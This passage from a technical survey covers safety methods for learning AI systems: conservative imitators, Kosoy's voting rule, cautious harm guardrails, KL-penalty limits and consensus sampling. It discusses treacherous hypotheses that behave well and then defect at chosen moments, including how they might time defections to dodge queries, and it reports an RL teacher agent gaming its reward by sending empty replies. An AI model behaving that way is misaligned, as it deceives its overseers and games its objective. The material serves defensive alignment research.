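For this experiment, the theorem limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10^50. This limit has no effect, because the sum can't exceed the number of rounds, which is far smaller. The theorem on bad events is just as weak here, since it rules out an event being certain under the imitator only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6 × 10^19).

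The experiment also does not test the defence against treachery. Each hypothesis was a fixed set of probabilities, so none could predict well until an opportune moment and then switch to harmful predictions.

### Christiano's counterexample

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the imitator as a way to limit what a treacherous hypothesis could do. Paul Christiano replied with a case that would be difficult for any such method.

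Suppose an imitator has 1,000 hypotheses with equal priors, one of them true, and faces 1,000 decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis disagrees and the rest recommend the right action. The imitator always sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others that remain, and can't tell when that one is right. It therefore has to query every time until the dangerous decision comes up, which could be the thousandth.

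The number of queries can therefore reach 1/*w*, whereas a Bayesian mixture's excess loss is at most ln(1/*w*), which is 6.9 nats here. Christiano thought that a correct model of a human probably had a prior below 2^(−10^14), which would make 1/*w* queries impossible.

Cohen agreed about the example but thought it didn't describe early learning realistically. He guessed that if the imitator's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. While each observation eliminates such a large fraction, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. Later, when only hypotheses that are deliberately waiting remain, the number of queries depends on their combined weight relative to the true one's. Christiano replied that if safety depends on this reasoning, the theorem ought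 to include it.

### Kosoy's voting rule

Kosoy sketched a rule that makes the count explicit. There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The rule relies on these assumptions:

- The true hypothesis has a prior of at least *w*, so the operator can discard every hypothesis with a smaller prior.
- The malign hypotheses have a combined prior of at most *M*.
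- A predictor that uses any part of the prior without malign hypotheses is safe.
- Asking the user is never less safe than acting.

In each round, add up the priors of the hypotheses that have made no errors so far. Let *p*₀ be the total for those that predict 0 and *p*₁ the total for those that predict 1. Then:

1. If *p*₀ is greater than *p*₁ + *M*, or *p*₁ is zero, choose 0.
2. If *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀ + *M*, or *p*₀ is zero, choose 1.
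3. Otherwise, query the user.

Unlike the imitator, this rule can follow a large majority even when some hypotheses disagree. It is safe under the assumptions because the winning side would still win without the malign hypotheses, which contribute at most *M* to its total.

To count the queries, start with the period when the surviving hypotheses have far more than *M* of prior weight between them. The rule queries only if the two sides are within *M* of each other, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. This can happen only about log₂(1/*M*) times. Once the surviving weight is close to *M*, each answer still eliminates at least one hypothesis with a prior of *w* or more, and only about *M*/*w* of those can fit. The total is therefore roughly

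log₂(1/*M*) + *M*/*w* queries

If *M* is 2^−90 and *w* is 2^−100, this comes to 90 + 1,024, or 1,114 queries. In Christiano's example, *M* is almost 1, so the second term is about 1/*w* and the rule doesn't reduce the number of queries.

Kosoy noted a weakness in the third assumption. A sequence of actions could be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless hypothesis.

### Whether the ratio is small enough

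Christiano accepted that Kosoy's rule settles the number of queries when the demonstrator is deterministic. For a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random, he expected the number to grow with (*M*/*w*)², because treacherous hypotheses could defect through small shifts in probability.

He worried mainly about the ratio, which he thought could well be 2^100 or more. That would mean at least 10^30 queries even in the deterministic case. Nobody has a reliable figure for the ratio, since the bit counts for the universal prior are mostly guesses.

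Cohen objected that a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean many queries, because one query is enough to expose a single treacherous hypothesis with 2^100 times the true one's weight. But Christiano pointed out that if a treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding 100 arbitrary bits to it produces about 2^100 treacherous programs that are no longer than the true one.

These programs would force separate queries only if they defected in different rounds. Cohen doubted that they would spread out their defections, because some moments are better than others for all of them. Using up the operator's patience also helps the group more than the program that does it. Christiano argued that a competent program would avoid a crowded moment if the imitator was likely to query then. Cohen answered that any defection triggers a query as long as the true hypothesis is in the kept set,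 so a quieter moment would be no safer.

### From hypotheses to neural networks

Christiano also argued that training a neural network resembles searching for the single best hypothesis, and that an efficient system will probably run only one hypothesis most of the time. Running enough hypotheses to detect every important disagreement could multiply the computation required by *M*/*w*. He questioned whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that would research how to organise the world, instead of handing control to trillions of machines at once.

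In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger objected that the method ruled out the problem by assuming the trained model was a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that Bayesian updating represents the training process, which chooses among models that might have aims of their own. Hubinger accepted this and became more enthusiastic about the result, but he still expected real training to find whichever well-performing model was easiest to reach, even if a better one existed.

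Kosoy proposed training many networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained the same way tend to behave alike, so they could all make the same mistake. Cohen agreed that the networks' errors might be correlated, and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

### A cautious estimate of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same idea to a guardrail, a check that can block another system's actions. They keep the leading hypotheses as the imitator does, but take the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. If α is less than δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every proposed action:

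true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept hypotheses

Suppose a hypothesis with 99.9% of the weight predicts no harm from an action, while the true hypothesis, with 0.1%, predicts a 90% chance of harm. The weighted average chance of harm is 0.09%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would let the action through. If the guardrail used the cautious estimate, which is 90%, it would block the action.

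The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is in the mixture, but it doesn't require independent observations. If the observations are independent and no two hypotheses make identical predictions, a simpler method eventually works. It uses the estimate from the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. The proof doesn't establish how many observations the method needs before it works.

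Someone also has to define and record harm. A hypothesis that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the system records harm agree while the recording works, so data from that period can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the kept set probably contains both. If the hypothesis about real harm also predicts that tampering with the records is harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

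Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and the agent has to learn which features raise the payout. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 rounds for each setting.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of all hypotheses | No explosions with a strict limit on risk, frequent explosions with a looser one |
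| Highest estimate, α close to 0 | Few explosions, but it blocked almost every action and earned little reward |
| Highest estimate, α in the middle | Roughly similar to the weighted average |
| Highest estimate, α close to 1 | Rarely blocked anything, frequent explosions |

Caution therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in this test. This is expected, because the simulation drew the true hypothesis from the same prior that the agent used, and none of the hypotheses was treacherous. With 1,024 possible sets of relevant features, the theorem also requires α below about 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee, and in that range the guardrail blocked almost everything.

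Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action. If every action carried a 10% risk, the machine would explode in 93% of 25-round episodes. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with finding a suitable cautious hypothesis quickly enough to use at run time.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* showed that a penalty for departing from a Bayesian mixture may not restrain a reward-seeking agent. Developers often train language models with a similar penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a base model that imitates human text.

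In the language-model experiment mentioned earlier, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and the researchers capped its total divergence from the base model at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

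The agent learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and the scoring system rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost no penalty. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also removed blank lines to fit more empty replies into the conversation. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the transcripts, it chose the unmodified base model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

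A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a share of roughly one in 22,000 (e^10). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent in such conversations. The base model apparently gave this simple behaviour a larger share than it has among the people the model imitated.

Their remedy is to use the conservative imitator as the base model. Its probability for an action is never higher than the demonstrator's while the true hypothesis is in the kept set, so

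divergence from the conservative imitator ≥ divergence from the demonstrator

An agent that keeps this penalty to at most 10 nats is therefore also within 10 nats of the real demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the penalty for taking it is infinite. With an ordinary mixture, the penalty for the same action might be only the ten bits (about 7 nats) from the earlier example.

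As before, the guarantee requires that the true hypothesis be in the mixture and that α be well below that hypothesis's prior. The agent must also be able to stop and ask, because the leading hypotheses may leave it no acceptable action. Keeping the agent close to human behaviour could also limit how far it exceeds human ability.

Cohen and colleagues tested the problem but not the remedy, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the conservative imitator for a large model. They think an ensemble of networks might help, but are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

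### Asking less often

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) is a later attempt to reduce the need for help. Its agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's regret and number of queries can both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even when some mistakes are permanent.

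*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the rule of taking the lowest probability. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow for a very large negative reward. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and potentially a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a set level. It also starts handovers at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3) in round *t*, which is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round one million.

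They prove that the number of rounds in which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds. They also prove that the agent's own choices cannot trigger an event that is simple enough to describe until a mentor has triggered it. This helps against policies that wait for a simple new event before changing their behaviour. The proofs again assume that the true environment is in the mixture, and the ideal agent cannot be computed exactly.

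### Agreement without a record

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a method that works with existing models. An operator has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The method draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models give it ÷ average of all *k* probabilities

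If it rejects the output, it tries again, up to *R* times, and then gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and *s* is 2. One model assigns a probability of 0.3% to an output containing a hidden message, and the other two assign it 0.0001% each. The method accepts that output about once in a thousand times it comes up. If the three probabilities were 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.2%, it would accept the output 75% of the time.

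Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average for the safest *s* of the *k* models. The method ignores past performance, so a model can't gain influence by behaving well and then exploit that influence. An attacker would have to corrupt more than *k* − *s* models in the same way.

The method requires safe models to give similar probabilities to the same outputs, but even harmless language models may overlap very little. If the method accepts 5% of the outputs it draws, it will fail to answer about 60% of the time after ten attempts. More attempts would produce more answers, but the limit on risk rises in proportion to the number of attempts.
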